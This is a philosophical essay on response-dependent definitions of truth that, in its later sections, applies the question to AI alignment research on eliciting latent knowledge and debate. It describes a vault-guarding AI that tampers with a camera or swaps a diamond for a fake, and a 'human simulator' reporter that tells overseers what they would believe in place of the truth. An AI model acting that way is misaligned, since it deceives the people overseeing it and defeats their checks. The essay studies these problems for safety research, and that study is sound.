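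The inference could also be wrong. If the judges had a poor theory of how reflectance relates to color, they might conclude that the chameleon was orange. The defender could insist that it would then be orange, but this makes its color depend on the state of optics in w*. Or the defender could require the judges to infer correctly, but that reintroduces the phrase "whatever leads people to judge correctly", which makes the definition trivial.

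The best option for color may be to let the judges in w* make a copy of the chameleon's skin, without the reflexes, and examine it in good light. They would see that the copy is red and infer that the chameleon in w is red too. This restores the role of eyesight, but it assumes, as the reference-fixing theory does, that surfaces with the same physical makeup have the same color. It also requires a physical description of the skin in w that is true whether or not anyone judges it to be.

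The difficulty is less serious in ethics, because an adviser can know the squash player's temper, strength and distance from the winner without being told what the player should do. The adviser's response is also a desire, not a judgment that something is desirable, so the definition need not be circular. But the advice can still depend on which facts the adviser knows. An adviser who did not know that the player would lose control would recommend the handshake. García Duque lists other things that might shape the advice, such as a suspicion that the player ignores unpleasant advice, and not all of them fit Smith's account of why the player should leave.

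Tubert's rule about capacities and unmotivated desires is meant to settle which facts about a person the adviser must hold fixed. To apply it, the adviser must know what the player can do and which of the player's desires rest on other desires. These are also claims about w, so the adviser's information about them limits how good the advice can be.

Someone who wants to define truth in general cannot give the judges a neutral set of facts. A description of the situation w is useful only if it is true of w. According to the definition, it is true of w if and only if judges considering w would judge that it is. But those judges also need a true description of w. Either this regress never ends, or at some point the judges rely on claims whose truth does not consist in anyone's judging them true.

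Some claims also can't be inferred from anything else. According to standard quantum mechanics, a radioactive atom's past doesn't determine whether it will decay in the next minute. If the description mentions neither the decay nor any trace of it, the judges can only guess whether it happened, and if the description mentions the decay itself, they have nothing left to judge. An outside judge can therefore help define color in terms of surfaces, or good advice in terms of a person's circumstances and desires, but some facts about w must be settled before the judge can begin.

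## Do good judges make a claim true or only detect its truth?

Even if a response-dependent definition can handle counterexamples like the chameleon and the unexamined pebble, and its biconditional is true, it doesn't follow that anyone's judgment makes anything true. People who think the facts are wholly independent of us can also accept that judges in good enough conditions would detect them, as a good thermometer detects a room's temperature without causing it.

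In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright describes realists as modest in supposing that what is true does not depend on what people believe, but presumptuous in supposing that people can often find it out. Realists who are confident enough that people can find out the truth will accept the biconditional. In *Replies Part III* (2012), Wright adds that realism can survive even where the best inquiry *must* reach the truth, provided that inquiry only responds to its subject matter, as opposed to cases where the thinker "has his thumb on the scales".

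### Wright's four conditions

Wright's tests for the order of determination apply to the provisoed form, C → (P ↔ J(P)). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright holds that our best judgments determine which things a concept applies to only if the formula for that concept meets four conditions:

1. *A priority*: anyone who has the concept can know by reflection that the formula is true.
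2. *Substantiality*: the description of C does not amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
3. *Independence*: the description of C does not presuppose any facts of the kind that the judges are supposed to determine.
4. The *extremal* condition: nothing explains why the formula meets the other three conditions better than the hypothesis that judgment determines the facts.

The lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004) give a reason for requiring the formula to be a priori. If we know it only from experience, we can conceive of its being false, which means conceiving of something square that the best judges would deny is square, or of something they would call square that isn't. To conceive of either case is already to think of squareness as independent of their judgments.

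### Red, pear-shaped and pain

Red seems to meet all four conditions. Anyone who has the concept knows that things are red if they look red to attentive people with normal eyesight in good light. Wright describes good conditions in terms of light, distance and eyesight, without mentioning correctness. He also doesn't mention the object's color. One look is usually enough, so he doesn't need to require that the color stay the same between looks. Observers must have the concept of red, but they can have it without knowing what color this object is. Wright sees no better explanation for all this than that our best judgments determine what is red.

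The conditions for judging "pear-shaped" also start with good light and a careful observer. But a single look isn't enough to judge shape reliably, since even a square tabletop looks like a trapezoid from most positions. The observer has to walk around the object, which takes time, so the object must not change shape in the meantime. Adding that requirement to C presupposes that the object has a shape before anyone has judged what it is, which violates independence. Wright suggests avoiding this by placing several observers around the object, having them all look at once, and accepting what most of them report.

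Even if this works, shape fails the a priority condition, because measurement outranks looking. Something is approximately square if and only if correct measurement would show that its sides are approximately equal and its angles approximately right. When we put this definition into the formula, we get:

If C holds, then judges judge that x is approximately square if and only if correct measurement would show that its sides are approximately equal and its angles approximately right.

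Nobody can know by reflection that eyes and rulers agree about shape. They mostly do, but Wright calls their agreement a "deep fact of experience". If a floor tile measured 30 by 31 centimeters but looked square to every observer, we would say that they were all wrong. By contrast, if a spectrometer indicated that ripe tomatoes were not red, we would suspect that it was badly calibrated.

A defender could reply that the judges should use rulers. But a ruler gives the right result only if its length stays the same as the judges move it from one side of the tile to the next. That is a fact about length, so this reply has the same problem with independence.

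Pain is different because it fails only the extremal condition. The formula is that if people have the concepts they need to consider whether they are in pain, then they are in pain if and only if they judge that they are. We can know this by reflection, and the condition about concepts is substantial and presupposes nothing about whether anyone is in pain. But people feel their pains directly and so have no opportunity to get them wrong, which explains the match between judgment and pain better than the idea that the judgment creates the pain. A newborn baby, who cannot make judgments about pain because it lacks the concept, can presumably still be in pain. So even judges who cannot be wrong may only be detecting a fact.

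The example of pain also raises a doubt about red. Yates points out that if Pettit's theory of how people learn the word "red" makes the biconditional a priori, it does so because of what it takes to have the concept, not because of the nature of redness. So Pettit's theory is a rival explanation of the kind the extremal condition excludes. Allen (2007), in *The Mind-Independence of Colour*, notes that philosophers usually take ordinary people to think of colors as mind-independent properties of objects, like shape and size. If ordinary people do think this, reflecting on the ordinary concept will not show that judgment determines color. Red passes Wright's tests only if his explanation of the a priori link is better than Pettit's.

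### "Whatever it takes"

For most subjects, substantiality is the hardest condition to satisfy. Yates illustrates the problem with two biconditionals about squareness. The first says that something is square if and only if, in conditions conducive to judging shape correctly by sight, it is disposed to look square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight. This is a priori only because the conditions include getting the answer right. The second instead requires that the object be well lit and in plain view and that the observers be statistically normal. It may be true, but it isn't a priori. Yates describes the resulting test for response-dependence as whether the biconditional is still a priori after substantial conditions replace the trivial ones.

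One might hope to find a compromise by idealizing the judges further. For the floor tile, this could go as follows:

| Conditions | Could the judges be wrong about whether the tile is square? |
|---|---|
| One look in good light | Yes, because of perspective |
| Simultaneous looks by several people from different positions | Yes, if the tile measures 30 by 31 centimeters |
| The same, followed by measurement with a steel ruler | Yes, if the ruler is inaccurate or slips |
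| The same, with nothing present that could mislead them | No, because the conditions exclude every source of error |

Each of the first three descriptions is substantial, but each leaves the judges some way to go wrong. We can add to the list whenever we discover a new source of error, but we can't know by reflection that it is complete. The last description rules out all error, but only by making the biconditional trivial.

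The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wright's conditions for color do not by themselves guarantee correct judgments. This is compatible with Hindriks's point that normal people in normal conditions cannot be wrong about a judgment-dependent concept if Wright is right about color, because the guarantee then comes from the role that people's judgments play in determining what is red. The list of conditions can therefore be short and ordinary. Judgments play no such role for the tile, so the list would have to exclude every error by itself. If a defender has to keep adding conditions to prevent mistakes, this is some evidence that the judges are tracking an independent fact.

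Wright's moral example is the claim that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge of this claim should examine Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could have foreseen, make no errors of logic or nonmoral fact, and pay full attention. But a callous person could do all this and still see nothing wrong with the remark. More information about Jones would not help, because the callous judge lacks moral sensitivity. Wright therefore adds that the judge must be morally suitable, for example by accepting the right moral principles. This requirement comes close to saying that the judge must be right, and it presupposes moral facts, so it violates both substantiality and independence. Wright concludes that moral qualities differ from colors in this respect.

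People's judgments about their own intentions seem more promising, since we normally accept what people tell us they intend. Wright's conditions are that they have the concept of intention, are attentive, and are not deceiving themselves. But Hossein Khani reports in *Intention and Judgment-Dependence* that Wright uses "self-deception" for any motivated condition that might leave people ignorant of, or mistaken about, their intentions. Excluding self-deception is therefore another way of requiring whatever it takes to judge correctly.

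Wright drops the requirement and lets us presume that a person is not deceiving herself unless we have evidence that she is. Suppose a smoker sincerely says that she intends to quit. We are entitled to believe her, but we might change our minds if she ordered a year's supply of cigarettes. Wright thinks that if her view of herself is coherent and fits what she does, nothing else makes it true that she intends to quit. Her judgments determine her intentions *defeasibly*, meaning that evidence of self-deception can override them.

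This solution keeps the conditions substantial, but the biconditional is no longer a priori true, since it is false of people who deceive themselves. We have only an a priori reason to believe it of any given person. The 2004 lecture notes raise the question of whether the possibility of self-deception shows that there are facts about people's intentions that don't depend on how they see themselves. Wright can answer that the smoker's behavior overrides her opinion, so no hidden fact is needed. But then her intention depends on her behavior as well as her judgment.

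The same problem arises if the judge is someone else. Some philosophers hold that people believe and want whatever an ideal interpreter would judge them to believe and want. Hossein Khani cites Alex Byrne's warning that the interpreter must not start out knowing people's beliefs and desires, since success would then be trivial. The interpreter has to work them out from something else, such as speech and behavior, and so may make mistakes.

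The Peircean definition of truth is even harder to defend, because it has to cover every subject. If its ideal judges' information includes the fact that P, the definition is trivial. If it includes only what investigators could learn by methods we can list, then we can't know by reflection that the evidence would never mislead them.

### The missing explanation

Johnston developed the worry that a disposition to look red can't explain why things look red into what philosophers call the missing-explanation argument. Yates presents it as follows:

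1. It is a priori and necessary that something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. This is the definition.
2. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red. This is part of thinking of red as a quality that we can sense.
3. If two claims are equivalent, a priori and necessarily, then we can replace one with the other in a true empirical explanation without getting something that is a priori false.
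4. By lines 1 and 3, we can replace "they are red" in line 2. We get: some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

The last statement is a priori false, since nothing explains itself in this way. Johnston keeps lines 2 and 3 and concludes that the definition is wrong. The argument applies only to concepts, such as red, whose application seems to explain our responses. As the 2004 lecture notes point out, "this smell nauseates people because it is nauseating" doesn't seem to be a genuine causal explanation, so the argument gives no reason to reject a response-dependent account of "nauseating."

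Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to our ordinary concept of red. Yates notes that the property of being red could still turn out to be a disposition to look red, if we could know this only from experience, as we know that water is H₂O.

Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied in 1993 that line 2 is ambiguous. When we ask why a tomato is disposed to look red, we may want to know what gives the tomato this disposition, or why it does look red when someone looks at it. They think that sensing a color requires only an explanation of why the tomato looks red. After the replacement, this explanation becomes "the tomato looks red because it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions". This isn't empty, because the tomato might have looked red for some other reason, such as a red lamp shining on it.

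Johnston responded by arguing that sensing a color does require the stronger explanation. Yates questions instead whether a disposition can cause anything. According to a principle associated with David Hume, a cause and its effect must be distinct, so that neither guarantees the other. If a thing that is disposed to look red *must* look red when a normal observer sees it in normal conditions, the disposition is too closely connected with the look to cause it. But Johnston's example of the packed glass, which is fragile yet survives a knock, suggests that the connection may be looser.

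Other replies target different lines of the argument. Alexander Miller's *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) raises a series of dilemmas for the argument. Yates reports that Miller also objects to line 3, on the grounds that replacing one side of the definition with the other is plausible only if both sides have the same content, which defenders of response-dependence needn't claim. Yates answers that if the two sides differ in content, it is hard to see how the definition could be a priori.

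Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, agrees with Johnston that the usual definition is flawed but thinks a better one avoids the argument. Bradley compares the change to the move from behaviorism to functionalism. Behaviorists identified pain with dispositions to behaviors such as wincing, while functionalists identify it with an inner state that causes the wincing. A similar account of color might say that to be red is to have a property that makes things look red. A tomato's surface can then cause it to look red, as common sense requires, and Johnston's argument no longer applies. But if the surface explains the look, it is harder to maintain that the judges make the tomato red.

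### Can judgments determine what people think?

Paul Boghossian objected in 1989, in a passage quoted in the 2004 lecture notes, that a judgment-dependent account of mental content (what someone believes, wants or intends) is incoherent. He allows that our judgments might determine what is fashionable, and perhaps what is red. But a judgment is itself a mental state with a content. If judgments determined all facts about content, they would need contents of their own before they could determine any.

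Suppose that Ben believes it is raining, and that this is so because he judges that he believes it. His judgment can make this so only if it is about rain rather than, say, snow. If its being about rain depends on a further judgment, we can ask whether that judgment's content depends on another, and so on without end. If its being about rain doesn't depend on a further judgment, at least one fact about content is independent of judgment.

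According to the lecture notes, this argument applies most directly to belief. The formula for intention has an intention on one side and a belief about that intention on the other, so it presupposes facts about what people believe, but not about what they intend. Still, it would be odd if intentions depended on judgment but beliefs did not.

Johnston raises a more general version of the objection, which also applies to color. The judgment that a tomato is red must already have content before it can help determine which things are red, and it seemingly can't have content unless "red" already applies to some things and not others. Johnston offers two replies. We can either define red by a response that doesn't involve the concept of red, such as a sensation, or accept that the facts and our judgments depend on each other.

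The best reply for Wright is that the account is not reductive. It assumes that people have thoughts and tries to explain why their judgments about their own intentions have special authority. This reply answers the charge of incoherence if the claim is only that the smoker's judgment helps make it true that she intends to quit. However, it means that the account cannot explain all mental content in terms of judgment.

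A definition of truth in general can't take thoughts for granted in this way, because "the judges judge that P" is also a claim that can be true or false. Under the definition, it is true if and only if suitable judges would judge that the judges judge that P. The definition also applies to this new claim, and to each one after it. These biconditionals are consistent, and a realist could accept all of them. But if each judgment is supposed to *make* the previous claim true, no judgment occurs except in virtue of another one. To stop the series, some judge must have made a judgment whether or not anyone would judge that they had made it.

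### A piano in the next room

Ordinary physical facts, such as whether there is a piano in the next room, are much more like shape than color. Suppose C requires good light and an attentive person with normal eyesight who looks around the room. That person would almost certainly be right, but we know this from experience. A hologram could look like a piano, and mirrors could hide a real one. To find out, we would try to touch or move it, and we would trust these tests over looking, just as we trust measuring the tile over looking at it. Searching a large room also takes time, so C would have to require that nobody move the piano during the search, which presupposes that the piano has a location before the judges reach a verdict. We could add observers and instruments until a mistake was practically impossible, but no substantial list of conditions would make the biconditional a priori.

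Wright proposes two further signs of realism in *Replies Part III*, and the piano shows both. First, the facts help explain things other than people's opinions about them. The piano dents the carpet and blocks a draft from the window, and it would do so even if nobody had an opinion about whether it was there. Second, when people disagree, at least one of them must have made a mistake, such as not looking carefully or relying on a misleading view. By contrast, two people can disagree about whether stewed tripe is delicious without either making such a mistake.

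By Wright's tests, therefore, good judges detect rather than determine whether the piano is in the room. This is compatible with moderate internalism, since a person can be well placed to judge a fact without helping to make it true. The judges' verdict is also only evidence, however good it is. If ten careful observers reported that the room was empty, and someone then walked into the piano in the dark, we would conclude that the observers had missed it.

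## Can an idealized human's judgment define the correct answer from an AI?

Whether a diamond is in a vault, like whether a piano is in the next room, is a fact that good judges can detect but don't determine. Suppose only an AI can detect whether the diamond is there, and people want to train it to tell them. To reward correct answers, they need a way to specify which answers are correct. One natural proposal is that the correct answer is the one people would give if they knew what the AI knows.

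### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about such a vault. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't follow most of what the AI does with the machinery, so the AI selects its actions by their results. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions, given what it shows now. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

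The video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequences of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false image. The predictor can forecast the video accurately in these cases only if its calculations reflect the tampering, so it seems natural to say that it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its trainers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second part to the system, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and can use the predictor's internal calculations.

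The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. To explain how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows and probabilities that specify how some variables depend on others. The human network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

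- The *direct translator* converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the human variables. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond, and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The direct translator therefore gives the answer that people should believe, while the human simulator gives the answer they would believe after seeing the video. These answers are the same in the simple training situations, so nothing in the data favors the direct translator. If people make predictable mistakes in labeling the data, the human simulator fits it better because it copies the mistakes. When the AI replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's is that it is still there.

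The human simulator would be a perfect reporter under one response-dependent definition:

P is true if and only if, were people to see the video and the actions, they would judge that P.

This definition is wrong because it counts a diamond as present whenever the camera shows one, even if the pedestal is empty. We could instead define the correct answer as what people should believe, but then we have to explain "should". A response-dependent definition tries to do this by saying that people should believe whatever they would believe in better conditions than sitting in front of a video. Its defender has to say what those conditions are.

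### Better judges

Christiano and colleagues look for training data on which the two reporters would give different answers. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the strategy would fail. Their goal is to train a reporter rather than to define truth, but each of the three strategies they consider replaces the person watching the video with someone in a better position to know what happened. We can therefore also read these replacements as increasingly idealized judges.

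The first judge is a person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 instead will find that none of them explains the video and conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator knows that the camera was tampered with and can label the video correctly.

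The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. During training, this reporter would disagree with the operator only where the operator had also fooled the predictor, and there the direct translator would be wrong too. But the AI might later use a method that no person could have thought of, such as exploiting an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory in conditions that look harmless to people. The reporter would miss this tampering. The operator's judgment is authoritative only about plans that a human operator could have made.

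The second judge is a person who has learned more about the world by doing science with the help of AI assistants. Here Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and that proposals for supervising them work, because they think a serious problem would remain even then. The predictor was trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. People may need more computation to learn the same things through experiments and arguments that they can follow. For example, training an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation than training one that only predicts the shape. If people can use only slightly more computation than it took to train the predictor, the predictor may still contain knowledge that they lack.

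This is a good objection to a training strategy, which someone has to carry out, but it does not refute a definition. The tomato in the abandoned greenhouse is red because of what an observer would have judged, even though nobody went there. Likewise, a definition of the correct answer can let the judge study for a million years. But nobody could run that procedure to find out which answers are correct, so the definition would not by itself provide any training data.

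The third judge adopts the AI's picture of the world. Under a proposal called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. If this works, people get the benefits of gradient descent without having to rediscover everything themselves.

| Judge | Tampering that the judge could still miss |
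|---|---|
| Person watching the video | Anything that doesn't show on camera |
| Operator who made the plan | Methods that no person could devise |
| Person who does science with AI assistants | Methods that rely on facts too expensive to discover this way |
| Person who adopts the AI's best model | Any tampering, if the model has no place for diamonds or cameras |

### A model without diamonds

The last row of the table describes what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. The builder hopes that the new model will add useful detail, for instance about transistors, without changing the meanings of "diamond" and "robber". But in the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video but couldn't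 use the model to tell whether the diamond was in the room. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, considers this problem central, and its announcement describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In the easiest mismatch to imagine, people think about solid objects and the AI represents only atoms. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but don't consider them very likely. An AI might also predict events from principles about societies that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy models that don't break down into anything a person would recognize as a concept. They wrote in 2021 that parts of large language models already looked somewhat like this, but that the language models might mostly be using human concepts that researchers hadn't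 yet found.

A definition of the correct answer in terms of people's judgment fails more seriously if they lose a concept than if they judge wrongly. Let P be "the diamond is in the vault", and suppose that adopting the AI's model would leave people with no concept of a diamond. They would then judge neither that P nor that not-P, so by the plain biconditional, neither P nor not-P is true. The diamond is therefore neither in the vault nor not in the vault, which is a contradiction in both intuitionistic and classical logic.

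The model might instead keep a variable called "diamond" but change its meaning. Christiano and colleagues think this would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed, because people would confidently answer a different question from the one they asked. Neither case is an example of the conditional fallacy, because what people learn makes them unable to understand the question but doesn't change where the diamond is.

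The natural fix is for people to keep their old concepts and study how the new model relates to them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Discovering the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. If people had the code and could watch it produce a video of themselves walking around, they might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might "click into place".

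They are not satisfied with this hope, and want to describe how people would recognize the right match for *any* model. It is not enough for the reporter's answers to look right to people, since a human simulator's answers would too. When a human concept corresponds to something very complicated in the model, a reporter could in effect invent the structure that people were looking for. This worry assumes that people could accept the wrong match, which is impossible if the correct match is by definition the one they would accept.

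A toy universe shows what the right match could be. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell in a grid lives or dies by simple rules that depend on its neighbors. Christiano and colleagues imagine inhabitants who can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each large block. The inhabitants explain the changing totals by supposing that there are various objects, including one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor represents only cells, but the objects correspond to exact patterns of live cells. When asked how likely it is that an object is in a certain place, the direct translator therefore adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which its pattern is there. The human simulator instead works out the totals that the inhabitants would see and what they would infer from them.

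In this universe, the correct answer depends on the cells. The inhabitants' judgments at most determine which pattern their word refers to, as on Pettit's account of "red". Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general what the direct translator should compute, or even why a suitable translation should exist. Their rough idea is that the predictor's model and the human one both make good predictions because both correspond to reality. A translation would therefore go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human model, with no step that depends on what a better-informed person would say.

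### The biconditional

The most promising definition in the spirit of these strategies has no budget and lets the judges keep their concepts:

An answer is correct if and only if the people who asked the question would judge it correct if they learned everything relevant that the AI knows and still understood the question as they do now.

If K stands for the condition that they have learned all this, the formula for a claim P is the plain biconditional with K as the favorable conditions:

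P ↔ (K □→ J(P))

This definition is better than the one based on the video, because if the AI knows that it swapped the diamond for a fake, people who learned what it knows would judge that the diamond was gone.

But the definition needs an account of what the AI knows. Suppose clever thieves fool both the owner and the AI, so that the predictor calculates that the diamond is safely on its pedestal. If "what the AI knows" covers everything it believes, people who learned it would also believe that the diamond was there, and the definition would count their false belief as true. If it covers only true beliefs, the definition uses the notion of truth it was supposed to explain, and it is trivial where the AI knows P itself. In this case, people who learned only the AI's true beliefs might not be able to tell where the diamond was. The biconditional therefore better describes what it would be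 for the AI to tell people everything it can than what it would be for its answer to be true.

Christiano and colleagues do not adopt this definition, or any other definition of truth. They restrict themselves to straightforward questions about the world, which they call narrow elicitation. A reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong to count as a counterexample. For example, someone who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the original has clearly robbed the vault, but it is unclear whether someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years has done so, so cases like the second don't count. Christiano and colleagues want answers to questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. This standard refers to an idealized judge only to select the questions, so it doesn't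 imply that the judge's verdict makes an answer correct.

One of their borderline cases shows how this works. Someone secretly replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They care about ruling out that false explanation and are happy to leave open whether it is the same chair.

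In the other case, people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes the flu, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests at a party fall ill. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people explain by miasma. They would like it to say that there was no miasma if someone had instead poisoned the guests, even though people might infer miasma. They regard this as a philosophical problem and would not reject a training strategy because of it.

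The biconditional gives a different result. People who learned everything the AI knows about viruses would probably stop believing in miasma, and would judge that there was none at either party. This may well be the better answer, but it wouldn't help the original people tell an infection from a poisoning. An idealized judge can reject a concept that a question uses, and the definition leaves open whether doing so counts as answering the question.

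Christiano and colleagues also leave "knowledge" undefined. They list signs that, taken together, strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer. For example, some feature of its calculations reliably varies with the fact in question, and this improves the model's predictions. They don't expect to have a formal definition of the problem until someone solves it, and write that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Researchers therefore have to judge whether a proposed counterexample is convincing, but their judgment doesn't determine where the diamond is.

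### Truthful and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem more formally and distinguishes three things that the biconditional conflates: what is true, what the AI believes and what an evaluator would say. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for features of the environment, squares for an AI's decisions, and diamonds for the score the AI receives in training. Arrows between circles stand for causal influence, and an arrow into a square means that the AI has that information when it decides.

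Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report that includes the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can use them to make a good guess. The developers have only the same report, so they can't check answers about sunshine against the facts, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score. Sunshine is a *latent* variable for the developers, meaning that they don't observe it.

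Giving a judge more information adds arrows to such a diagram. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues would represent the telescope as a new arrow into Galle's decision. More arrows are not always enough, because a drone might send its operator the laser measurements it uses to steer and the operator might be unable to interpret them. To learn the information the drone uses, the operator needs a better model of the world as well as better data.

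The two central definitions concern an answer to a question about some variable Y:

- An answer is *truthful* if and only if it gives the actual value of Y.
- An answer is *honest* if and only if it gives a value of Y that is at least as probable as any other, according to the AI's own model of the world and the information it has.

A soccer referee who trusts linesmen that are 99 percent accurate will occasionally make an honest call that isn't truthful. So will a referee who overrules perfectly accurate linesmen because of a mistaken suspicion that they take bribes. Truthfulness is defined only in terms of the world, and honesty only in terms of the AI's beliefs, so neither definition refers to what a judge would say.

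Friedl and colleagues prove that the two kinds of answer coincide for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information to settle the question. This holds in almost all environments of a certain kind, in which, among other things, the AI's answer doesn't affect anything else that matters to its score. Rewarding true answers might therefore produce an honest AI, but developers can reward only the answers that they, or some other evaluator, *think* are true. Training could therefore produce an *evaluation simulator*, an AI that gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. The human simulator is an example.

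If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI with the best possible score is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The impossibility theorem covers the more favorable case of a perfect training set. It makes four assumptions:

1. The score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training.
3. The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
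4. The training strategy is indifferent between AIs that perform optimally in training, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

It follows that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. The proof compares two scoring rules. One rewards the answer most likely to be true given the AI's information, and the other rewards the answer that matches the evaluator's. By assumption 2, they reward the same answers throughout training. An AI that always tries to match the evaluator is therefore optimal in training by both rules, and by assumption 4, the strategy may produce it. By assumption 3, this AI will repeat the evaluator's mistake in some situation outside training. For instance, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set as working or broken. An AI trained on these labels could learn either to detect broken programs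 or to predict the engineer's opinion, and its answers would differ only when a program contained a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The paper's title is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that training *may* go wrong. Developers could avoid the result by giving up assumption 4 and choosing between AIs on grounds other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. Christiano and colleagues had already considered several ways to favor the direct translator, such as penalizing complicated reporters, but found possible counterexamples to each. For example, if the predictor's model is large enough, translating from it could be more complicated than simulating a person.

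The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to reject assumption 3. If an evaluator would never make a mistake, the two scoring rules always agree, and simulating the evaluator does no harm. Someone who accepts the biconditional might claim that people who have learned everything the AI knows are such evaluators, because their verdicts define the correct answer and so can't be mistaken. But the same argument would work for the person watching the video. If we defined the correct answer as whatever that person would say, assumption 3 would be false and the theorem would not apply, but the diamond would still be missing. To show that the better-informed judges are an improvement, a defender of the biconditional needs to compare their verdicts with the diamond's actual location, which the definition does not supply.

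Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the AI's model has the same variables as the environment and that questions refer to them unambiguously. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable Y that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. Their definition of honesty requires the AI to have probabilities for the values of Y, so it doesn't cover an AI whose model lacks Y. Truthfulness is still well defined for such an AI, because it depends only on the value of Y.

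### Correctness in debate

Research on AI debate comes closer to defining correctness by human judgment. In a debate, two AIs argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. The debaters break a difficult claim down into simpler ones until they reach a claim that the person can judge directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, represent human judgment as an oracle, a function O that returns yes or no for any question. In one of the basic classes of problems they define, the correct answer to x is yes if and only if there is a proof y that a fixed checking procedure M accepts when it can consult the oracle:

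The answer to x is yes ↔ there is a y such that Mᴼ(x, y) = 1

The correct answer to a hard question therefore depends, by definition, on what people would say about easier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues refer at one point to the "ground-truth oracle". *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) likewise describes formal work on debate as treating human judgments "as defining what is correct".

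*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework. In its example, Alice, an AI that has written a social science paper, defends one of the paper's assumptions by claiming that two-thirds of the published papers on the topic are correct and support it. Everyone has agreed that a majority is enough. If there is no such majority, Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob, the opposing AI, can pick one of Alice's supporting papers at random and have at least a one-in-four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of finding a mistake. If Alice claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

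Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, but the proof takes the human verdicts as given. If people systematically misjudge a certain kind of paper, the winning answer will meet the theorem's definition of correctness but may still be false. The oracle that represents human judgment is also a fixed function, so its answer to a question doesn't depend on whether anyone asks. The theorems therefore rule out by assumption the possibility behind the conditional fallacy, that consulting the judge could change what the judge is asked about. This is a reasonable simplification for papers about how to check long arguments efficiently.

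Researchers considering whether debate would make an actual AI safe treat human judgment as evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an enormous computation, also called M, that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every branch. M is too large to run, so debate is supposed to reach approximately the same answers with less computation. This M is in effect an idealized human judge, and a defender of response-dependence could define the correct answer as its output.

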